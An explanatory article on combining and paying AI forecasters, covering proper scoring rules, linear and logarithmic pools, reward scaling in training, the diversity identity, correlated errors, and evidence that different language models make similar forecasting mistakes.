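# Combining and Paying Many AI Forecasters

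## What is being combined, and what counts as payment?

An AI forecaster is a language model that uses its prompt, search tools and context to estimate the probability of a future event. Its forecasts cost little, so one person can collect dozens of them, merge them into one number and reward the forecasters that did well. Statisticians and economists developed most of the theory of combining and rewarding forecasts for human forecasters. That theory fits AI forecasters less well, because many of them were trained on much the same text and anyone can run the same one a hundred times.

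One could ask ten copies of a single model (separate runs on the same question), or ten models from ten developers, whether respiratory infections in the United States will fall by half by 2040. Either way, one gets ten probabilities. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander put a question like this to two commercial systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch answered 7% and Preseen 8.8%, while a human expert gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The FutureSearch run took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The two systems' answers are close, but we can't tell from that alone whether they found separate evidence or read the same articles.

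Ten copies of one model have the same training, but their answers can still differ. A language model draws each word at random from a distribution, so two runs of the same prompt can reason differently and reach different numbers. The operator may also vary the prompt, and runs that search the web can retrieve different documents. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that writes its own search queries, reads articles and runs small programs before it gives a probability, so one unlucky query early on can change the rest of the run.

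Ten different models differ in all these ways and in their training, though training may matter less than one would guess. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, surveyed 39 developers who had entered bots in its autumn 2025 tournament. It concluded that when everyone builds on frontier models, the scaffold (the surrounding program of prompts, tools and research steps) makes a much larger difference.

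### Probabilities and scores

A forecasting question specifies an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define the forecast as the probability of a "yes" given the information available before the time of the forecast, which is earlier than the question's date. A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong even once the answer is known, so judging it requires a scoring rule.

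The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an uninformed forecast of 50% always scores 0.25 (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of 0.

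Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects its best score by reporting what it believes. The weak version of this property requires only that no other report do better in expectation, so a rule that always pays nothing satisfies it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this example as the reason to want the strict version, which requires every other report to do worse in expectation. From here on, "proper" means strictly proper.

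A forecaster that believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it reports 0.7. If it exaggerates to 0.9, it expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if it had reported 50%. The table compares these figures with the logarithmic score and a naive rule, also from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, that pays the probability given to the actual outcome.

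| Report (belief 0.7) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected payment, naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

The naive rule looks reasonable and rewards claiming certainty.

The Brier result holds for any belief p. If the forecaster reports q, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the expected reward as −(1 − p)q² − p(1 − q)². The expected loss is the negative of this, which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the event, and the choice of report doesn't affect it. The second term is the extra loss from misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

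A sponsor can turn a score into a payment by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper under that change. So a sponsor might pay $10 minus $10 times the Brier score. The honest forecaster above would then expect $7.90 and the exaggerator $7.50. Small lies cost very little because the expected penalty grows with the square of the distance between the report and the forecaster's true belief. A report of 0.75 would cost two and a half cents.

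The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score can fall without limit. A forecaster that said 99.9% "yes" gets −6.9 when the answer is "no", and one that said 100% gets minus infinity. Programmers usually limit how close the probability can get to 0 or 1 so that the score stays finite, but Ye and colleagues note that the rule is then no longer exactly proper over the full range of reports.

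### Two pools

A pool is the single forecast made by combining several. The linear pool averages the probabilities. For yes/no questions, the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds. The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and the log-odds are their logarithm.

Suppose one forecaster states 0.5 and another 0.9. The linear pool gives 0.7. The logarithmic pool converts the forecasts to odds of 1 and 9 and averages their logarithms, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the odds. The result is odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. The gap between the two pools widens near certainty. If the second forecaster moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the linear pool rises only to about 0.75, while the logarithmic pool rises to 0.91. When all members state the same number, both pools return that number, whether the members are ten copies of one model or ten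 unrelated forecasters with separate evidence.

Either pool can weight its members unequally, as long as the weights are not negative and add up to 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9, the linear pool falls to 0.58.

### Three kinds of payment

"Paying" an AI forecaster can mean giving money to its operator, rewarding a model in training, or giving a forecaster more influence in a combined system. The theory of scoring rules, developed for human forecasters, assumes that a forecaster wants the payment (self-interest), values it in proportion to its size (risk neutrality), and has beliefs that the payment won't change (fixed beliefs). These assumptions hold to different degrees in the three cases.

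Money is the familiar form of payment. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers bot developers $175,000 a year in prizes, much of it through a $50,000 tournament that repeats every four months. Other developers try to make money by trading. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, though he didn't expect to repeat it.

Operators are people or firms, so it is safe to assume they are self-interested, but less safe to assume they are risk-neutral. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) observes that scoring rules implicitly assume an expert who maximises expected utility, and a dollar payment matches that assumption only if utility rises linearly with dollars. If an operator's utility is instead the square root of the payment, and the payment is $1 minus the Brier score, an operator with a belief of 0.7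 does best by reporting about 0.65, because moving the report towards 50% raises the payment in the worse outcome. This hardly matters for small prizes, but it might for an operator living off the payments. The theory also treats beliefs as fixed, but an operator can buy a better search tool before reporting, and prizes are often meant to encourage this.

In training, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model, making answers with higher rewards more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reward was minus the Brier score. Unreadable answers received −1 under one scheme, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong, and −0.25 under a milder scheme, the same as a forecast of 50%.

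The training algorithm does the maximising, so we don't need to assume that the model is self-interested. The algorithm is also risk-neutral, because it raises average reward, as long as it doesn't change the scale of the rewards. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does change the scale. It draws several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues proved that the subtraction keeps the honest report as the target, but the division can shift the target by giving more weight to outcomes under which the group's scores vary less.

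The shift can be calculated for a large group of reports clustered tightly around 0.7, when 0.7 is also the correct probability. A small change in the report moves the Brier score by 0.6 times the change if the event happens and by 1.4 times if it doesn't, so the standard deviations of the scores in the two cases are in the ratio 3 to 7. Dividing by them turns the correct odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, and training pulls the reports towards 0.84. With several possible outcomes, the distortion can also spread probability more evenly across them or shift it from one to another. In the AlphaBet experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but left the accuracy of the top-ranked outcome largely unchanged, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

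The assumption that a forecaster's beliefs are fixed fails in training, because training is meant to change what the model concludes. Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into two gaps. The information gap is between the probability supported by all the available documents and the probability supported by the documents the forecaster found. The reporting gap is between that second probability and the one the forecaster states. If the full record supports 0.9, the articles the forecaster read support 0.7 and it says 0.8, the information gap under the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Averaged over many questions, the two gaps add up to the whole shortfall. The theory of honest reporting addresses only the reporting gap. The AlphaBet training narrowed both gaps, according to tests in which the researchers swapped which model gathered the evidence and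 which one read it.

Properness also determines where training should end up, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite run will get there. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as rewards for the same base model on the same yes/no news questions, and the resulting forecasters behaved differently. Because the study used only one model and one dataset, the result is more a reason to avoid treating proper rules as interchangeable than a basis for ranking them.

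The third kind of payment is influence. A combined system gives forecasters with better records more weight, or a larger budget for computing or trading. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (2026) describes a typical method for numerical forecasts. The method adds up each model's past error scores and gives models with lower totals larger weights in a linear combination. One parameter controls how strongly the weights favour those models.

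Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, asked what happens when the forecasters care about those weights. Their motivating case was FiveThirtyEight, which rated pollsters and weighted their polls accordingly, so a pollster's rating could affect its income. They studied a standard method that multiplies each expert's weight by one minus a small multiple of its loss. Experts who maximise their expected weight report honestly if the loss is the Brier score, but not if it is the distance between forecast and outcome. With the distance loss, an expert who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. In the paper's example, two experts believe 0.49 and 1, which together favour "yes", but the first reports 0 and the result is a tie.

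How much of this applies to an AI forecaster depends on who can react to its weight. A frozen model gives the same distribution of answers whether its weight is 0.1 or 0.9, so assumptions about self-interest and risk neutrality don't apply. Even an improper scoring rule won't make it misreport, though the rule may still give weight to the wrong models. Incentives matter again if an operator earns money according to the weight, or if a developer trains the model to raise it. Payment in weight alone leaves a forecaster's beliefs unchanged, but a larger budget may change them by letting it run more searches and learn something new.

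### How good the forecasters are

Researchers usually compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this comparison on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to data series such as share prices or counts of protests, and market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the first results, from 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters clearly outperformed the best model on 200 questions (p < 0.001). Leading models of the time did only about as well as the median forecast from a survey of the public.

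By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported a system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several systems on its tournament leaderboard. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, already combines an ensemble of models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It had a p-value of 0.41 on a test of equal accuracy with superforecasters, while entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

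The comparison has serious caveats. The main one, which the institute itself lists, is that superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, adds in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas teams do better, and that some "market" questions need only a sports database or climate records. Copying the market price is also a problem on the market questions, since Dominus (2026) found no entrant that reliably beat the price it had been given.

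Other evidence still suggests a close race. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that professionals led a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest by a margin well within chance. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he attributes the change to research capacity, saying that an AI agent does in half an hour what would take him a week. He still finds agents that misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much.

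The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On 19 November, after talking to people there, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI still did worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

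## When does a crowd of forecasters beat its members?

An ensemble like Cassi AI's should bring some benefit because, under the Brier score, a linear pool is mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as its members do on average. The improvement depends only on how far apart the members' forecasts are.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this result for neural networks, but the proof works for any forecasters. Call a member's forecast f, the mean of all the forecasts m and the outcome o. Each member's error splits into two parts:

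f − o = (f − m) + (m − o)

Now square both sides and average over the members. The squared parts become the diversity term and the pool's squared error. The cross term is 2(m − o) times the average of f − m, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging gives:

pool's squared error = members' average squared error − diversity term

Suppose two forecasters say 0.4 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The pooled forecast is 0.6, which is 0.2 away from each of theirs, so the diversity term is 0.04 and the pool's squared error is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the members' squared errors average 0.40 and the pool's is 0.36. Pooling reduces the error by 0.04 either way, so an operator can calculate the reduction before knowing the outcome. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks contain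 no more information than one, and averaging likewise would not have reduced the error if both forecasters had said 0.6.

The logarithmic score has a similar guarantee, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. When the event happens in this example, the pool scores −0.51 and its members average −0.57.

### Which members does the pool beat?

The guarantee covers only the average member. The forecaster that said 0.8 had a squared error of 0.04, a quarter of the pool's. A linear pool can never beat its best member on a single yes/no question. The outcome is 0 or 1, so all the forecasts err in the same direction, and their mean can't be closer to the outcome than the closest of them. A crowd guessing the weight of an ox can beat its best member, because some guesses will be too high and others too low.

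Over many questions, the pool can beat every member because the best member changes from one question to the next. If the two forecasters swap their answers on another event that happens, each averages 0.20 over the two questions and the pool averages 0.16. In general, a pool of two beats its better member when the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the average squared distance between their forecasts. For example, if two forecasters have Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.19 and their forecasts always differ by 0.2, the pool scores 0.17 − 0.01 = 0.16, which is worse than the better forecaster's 0.15. If their forecasts always differ by 0.3, the pool scores 0.1475 and narrowly beats both.

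The pool can also do worse than most of its members. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.9, one says 0.1, and the event happens. The pooled forecast is 0.82, with a squared error of 0.03. The members' average squared error is 0.09, but the forecast of 0.1 accounts for nearly all of it. The other nine forecasters each have a squared error of only 0.01, which is lower than the pool's.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The mean forecast beat every member in less than 2% of cases, and it beat most members in less than 70%. When they replaced the economists with simulated unbiased forecasters, the mean beat most members nearly every time. Nobody knows beforehand which economist will do best, so I still think the mean is a sensible choice for someone who can't tell them apart,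 since it usually beats most of them.

More disagreement helps a crowd if its members don't become less accurate, but the two terms on the right-hand side of the identity don't move independently. If the forecaster that gave 0.4 had given 0 instead, the diversity term would have quadrupled to 0.16, but the average squared error would have risen to 0.52 and the pool's squared error from 0.16 to 0.36. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a case in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. In the Philadelphia data, Reia and Fontanari found that a wider spread of forecasts went with larger crowd errors, perhaps because hard questions produce both.

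Language models can meet this condition, at least narrowly. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.273 to 0.413 and averaged about 0.34, while the linear pool scored 0.266. The diversity term was therefore about 0.08, just enough to put the pool ahead of the best model. But both did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. The models had no web search, and some may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

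### Errors in common

The identity gives the saving for a particular set of forecasts. To predict how much a crowd gains as it grows, we need to know how its members' errors are related. Suppose that N forecasters make errors that average zero over many questions and have the same variance, s², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors is made up of N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

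s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance is s²/N. We can therefore ask how many independent forecasters would do as well as the actual crowd. Setting s²/n equal to the expression above and solving for n gives:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) credits this formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985), whose *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* calls the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". As the crowd grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

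| Forecasters (N) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

At an error correlation of 0.4, ten forecasters are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding another 90 raises that number by less than 0.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would raise the number for the original ten to 3.6. If the correlation varies between pairs, the formula still holds with the average correlation, as long as the errors have equal variances and the pool weights all forecasters equally.

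Human experts can make very similar judgments. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study they describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. That last figure may overstate the problem, because the formula uses the correlation between errors, and good forecasts rise and fall together with the truth even when their errors are unrelated.

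A lower correlation doesn't always mean a more accurate crowd. Suppose the errors that forecasters share have a variance of 0.7 and their private errors have a variance of 0.3. The correlation is 0.7, and even an infinite crowd has an error variance of 0.7. If the forecasters become sloppier and their private variance rises to 1.3, the correlation falls to 0.35 and the ceiling on the effective number of forecasters doubles to 2.9. Yet an infinite crowd is no more accurate than before, and any finite crowd is less accurate.

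On yes/no questions, forecasters' errors measured against the outcome can be highly correlated even when their errors in estimating the probability are independent. Suppose the available evidence supports a probability of 0.7, and each forecaster misses that number by an independent amount with a variance of 0.01. Each forecaster's expected squared error against the outcome is then 0.22, of which 0.21 comes from the event's own uncertainty. All the forecasters share that part, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.95. Averaging many forecasts can remove the 0.01 but not the 0.21.

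The analysis so far assumes that errors average zero. If all members also share a bias b, the pool's expected squared error is b² plus the variance above, and adding members never reduces b². Ten forecasters who each overstate a probability by 0.1 produce a pool that overstates it by 0.1. Switching to a median or a trimmed mean doesn't help, because adding the same amount to every forecast shifts the mean, median and trimmed mean by that amount (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*). The diversity term doesn't reveal a shared bias, since forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 are equally far apart whether the right answer is 0.75 or 0.25.

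### How human crowds go wrong

People who see one another's answers may start to make the same errors. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, split into 12 equal groups. The students answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. For two questions they saw nobody else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every member's estimates. The researchers paid for accuracy, up to 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, but not for agreement.

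A few huge guesses distorted the arithmetic means. The mean first estimate for murders was 838, while the geometric mean was 174 and the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the estimates. In the groups that shared information, the estimates became much less diverse, but the collective error did not fall significantly. The students still became more confident. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, so an outsider relying on that range was more likely to be misled.

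The diversity identity shows that this result is better than the paper's title suggests. If the group's squared error stays about the same while its diversity shrinks, the members' average squared error must shrink too. The students did learn from one another, and their agreement did no harm to someone who only wanted the group's average, though it misled anyone who took it as evidence of accuracy.

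Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that influence can also improve the group's average, depending on who sees whose answers. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), Becker describes the experiment, in which people made estimates, such as the number of gumballs in a jar, before and after seeing others' answers. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's. The average improved in decentralised networks, where everyone has the same number of contacts. In centralised networks, where a few people have outsized influence, the result depended on whether those people happened to be right.

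A decentralised group's average improves when its more accurate members revise their guesses less than the others do. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 100, 120, 140 and 160, for an average of 130. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses get closer together but the average stays at 130. If the person who guessed 100 keeps that guess and the others move halfway, the average falls to about 126.

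Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of network centralisation depended on how the initial estimates were distributed. The same network could therefore help on one question and hurt on another.

Influence can do more damage when people act in turn and see only what others chose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled this in 1992 as an information cascade. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They bet in turn, seeing the earlier bets but not the clues behind them.

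Ann bets first and follows her clue, which points to "true". Ben can work out her clue from her bet. If his own clue disagreed, the two would cancel out, and we assume he would then follow his own. He bets "true", so Cara knows both their clues pointed that way. Even if hers points to "false", the combined evidence favours "true" by odds of 7 to 3. She bets "true" whatever her clue, so her bet reveals nothing about it. Everyone after her has the same public evidence as she did and makes the same choice.

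The cascade is wrong when the two clues that start it are wrong, and a hundred unanimous bets may contain no more information than those two clues. If Ann and Ben disagree, their clues cancel and the process starts again with Cara, so the probability of ending in a wrong cascade is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. It rises to about 25% if people whose evidence is balanced toss a coin. If a hundred people instead revealed their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

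The problem arises because forecasters see each other's bets instead of their probabilities. If Ann reported 0.70 and Ben then reported 0.84, Cara could infer Ben's clue from the change. She would report 0.93 or 0.70 depending on her own clue, and the next person could infer that clue from her report.

Crowds can also go wrong when their members don't influence each other. Simmons and colleagues (2011) studied American football fans betting against a point spread, the handicap that a bookmaker gives the stronger team. The fans systematically favoured the stronger teams, even when the spread made them the worse bet. Adding more bettors with the same intuition would not have corrected this. Reia and Fontanari describe another shared bias, anchoring. If an experimenter mentions the number 400 to one group and 800 to another before asking how many sweets are in a jar, the two groups' averages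 will be far apart. A number in a prompt might bias every copy of a model in the same way. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that letting members of a biased crowd see each other's estimates can make matters worse, by bunching the estimates more tightly around the wrong answer.

### The COVID-19 ensemble

During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined forecasts from dozens of research groups. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured each model's average absolute error relative to a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation, so a score of 1 means no improvement and lower is better. From April 2020 to November 2021, the median of 28 models forecasting deaths scored 0.87, the best scored 0.67 and the ensemble scored 0.66. The ensemble was much more accurate than a typical model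 but barely more accurate than the best one, which nobody could have identified in advance. The CDC's influenza ensemble ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022.

Independent errors would have given a far better result. Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 unbiased models that each score 0.95 and calculate that their average would score 0.03. That is too optimistic because they divide the score by 28. Averaging independent errors divides their variance by 28, but divides a typical absolute error by only the square root of 28, about 5.3. The correct score is about 0.18, compared with the actual ensemble's 0.66.

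Among models forecasting COVID-19 cases, the average error correlation was about 0.60. At that correlation, averaging 28 models is equivalent to averaging 1.6 independent ones, and it cuts a typical error by only 22%. The median model forecasting deaths scored 0.87, so a 22% cut predicts an ensemble score of 0.68, close to the actual 0.66. The match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the scores from death forecasts, and the calculation assumes unbiased models of equal quality. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the case models into three clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.82, which means many of the models were nearly copies of one another.

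They attribute this partly to shared data and partly to incentives. Most groups relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and tuned their models for stand-alone accuracy, which the forecasting contests reported and rewarded. Under those rules, a near copy of the leading model ranks above a slightly less accurate model built on new data, even if the second model would improve the ensemble more.

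## How alike are the errors of different AI forecasters?

Language models from rival companies could also make nearly the same forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The prompt gave each question with some background and asked for a probability without an explanation. The results therefore describe older models giving quick answers, not the research agents that now lead the rankings.

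Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome and correlated the models' errors across questions. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, three models with that mean correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of models grows.) Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident, and dropping them left the mean correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise.

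If AI forecasters make similar errors, people who consult them might pick up the same errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, comparing the Metaculus community's forecasts shortly before the launch with those a few months later. The community did move towards the models' answers (r = 0.20), but both could have been moving towards the truth. After controlling for that, Spiro estimated that the community closed 2.3% of the gap between its old forecast and the models', which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36). For a gap of 20 percentage points, this would be a shift of about half a percentage point.

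This null result is weak evidence that people are unaffected. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but the study's standard error implies it would take about 1,300. The Metaculus community also had little reason to defer to the models, because its Brier score of 0.084 was better than the 0.161 of the best model, Claude.

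### The outcome that everyone shares

The figure of 0.77 overstates how alike the models' judgments are, because the shared outcome raises error correlations on yes/no questions, as in the earlier example where they reached 0.95. The size of the effect depends on how noisy the forecasts are. Suppose the true chance of an event is t, and each forecaster reports t plus some independent noise with variance s². The luck of the outcome adds an error that everyone shares, with variance t(1 − t), so the correlation between two forecasters' errors is:

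t(1 − t) / (t(1 − t) + s²)

For a true chance of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, this is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. That is higher than Spiro's 0.77, even though these two forecasters share no misjudgment. Their forecasts typically differ by 0.28, and averaging them halves the 0.04 that comes from noise, but the effective-number formula would still give a count of 1.07 forecasters.

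*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) calls the idea that an event has a true chance controversial, and links forecasts directly to outcomes instead. Here, t can mean the probability supported by all the evidence anyone had at the time.

Spiro's published figures let us calculate how far apart the three models' forecasts were, because the outcome cancels when we subtract one model's error from another's. GPT-4o and Claude differed by about 0.25 (root mean square), and Gemini differed from each of them by about 0.29. That gives a diversity term of about 0.026, which is how much lower the linear pool's Brier score would be than the models' average of 0.175. The pool would therefore have scored about 0.150, better than Claude alone, so consulting all three would have helped more than the phrase "single oracle" suggests.

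We can also estimate how much of the correlation came from luck. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162, of which about 0.125 was shared. Luck in the outcomes can account for at most about 0.084 of the shared part, because that was the community's entire Brier score. Subtracting 0.084 leaves 0.041 of shared misjudgment and 0.037 of misjudgment specific to each model, a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between the models' misjudgments was therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.77. This calculation assumes that the community's forecasts already reflected whatever the models knew, which would be false if outcomes had leaked to the models. The shared misjudgment also includes errors the models made because they lacked news that the community had.

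Spiro's comparison with people has a similar problem. The paper cites *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) for its claim that errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That work is about averaging judgments of facts such as next quarter's unemployment rate. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an earlier manuscript by Mannes, Soll and Larrick from the same project, used laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, along with about 28,000 economic forecasts, and scored them by their distance from the true number. None of these judgments has an outcome of 0 or 1, so the human range and Spiro's 0.77 don't measure the same thing.

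Even for numerical estimates, an error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 looks low. At 0.3, averaging a large panel of equally good, unbiased judges should cut the typical error by about 45%. Mannes and colleagues found a reduction of 37% in the laboratory data and 21% among the economists, which suggests higher correlations or shared biases. A fair comparison would use the errors of individual Metaculus members on the same 568 questions, which would probably also correlate at well above 0.3.

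### Better ways to measure similarity

The simplest alternative is to measure the spread of the forecasts, which doesn't depend on the outcome and directly determines how much averaging improves the score. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models predict wins, draws and losses in 104 football matches. The individual models had Brier scores between 0.506 and 0.546, and averaging their forecasts improved on the mean of those scores by only 0.0047. The models' probabilities also had a mean correlation of 0.943, though good forecasters would agree on most of the favourites anyway. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) likewise correlates forecasts instead of errors, so its figures aren't comparable with Spiro's.

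To find shared mistakes, which spread can't reveal, researchers usually turn to questions with known answers, where luck plays no part, and check whether models get the same ones wrong. Raw agreement is misleading here because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes were independent (0.9² + 0.1²). An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

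(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of the questions, their error consistency would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. In CAPA, observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn at random from the two forecasts would match. Expected agreement depends on the average probability each model gives to the correct answer.

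In the earlier example with a true chance of 0.5 and independent noise, CAPA is correctly zero. But it doesn't always remove the effect of luck in the outcomes. Suppose half of all events have a true chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and two forecasters always report the true chance. Their observed agreement is 0.82. Each gives the actual outcome an average probability of 0.82, so their expected agreement is 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.70. CAPA is then about 0.39, though neither forecaster has misjudged anything. CAPA works best on multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, which it was designed for.

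On such questions, more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

A third measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this for two sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of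 the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but an equal vote can also do worse than the best model because weaker models outvote it.

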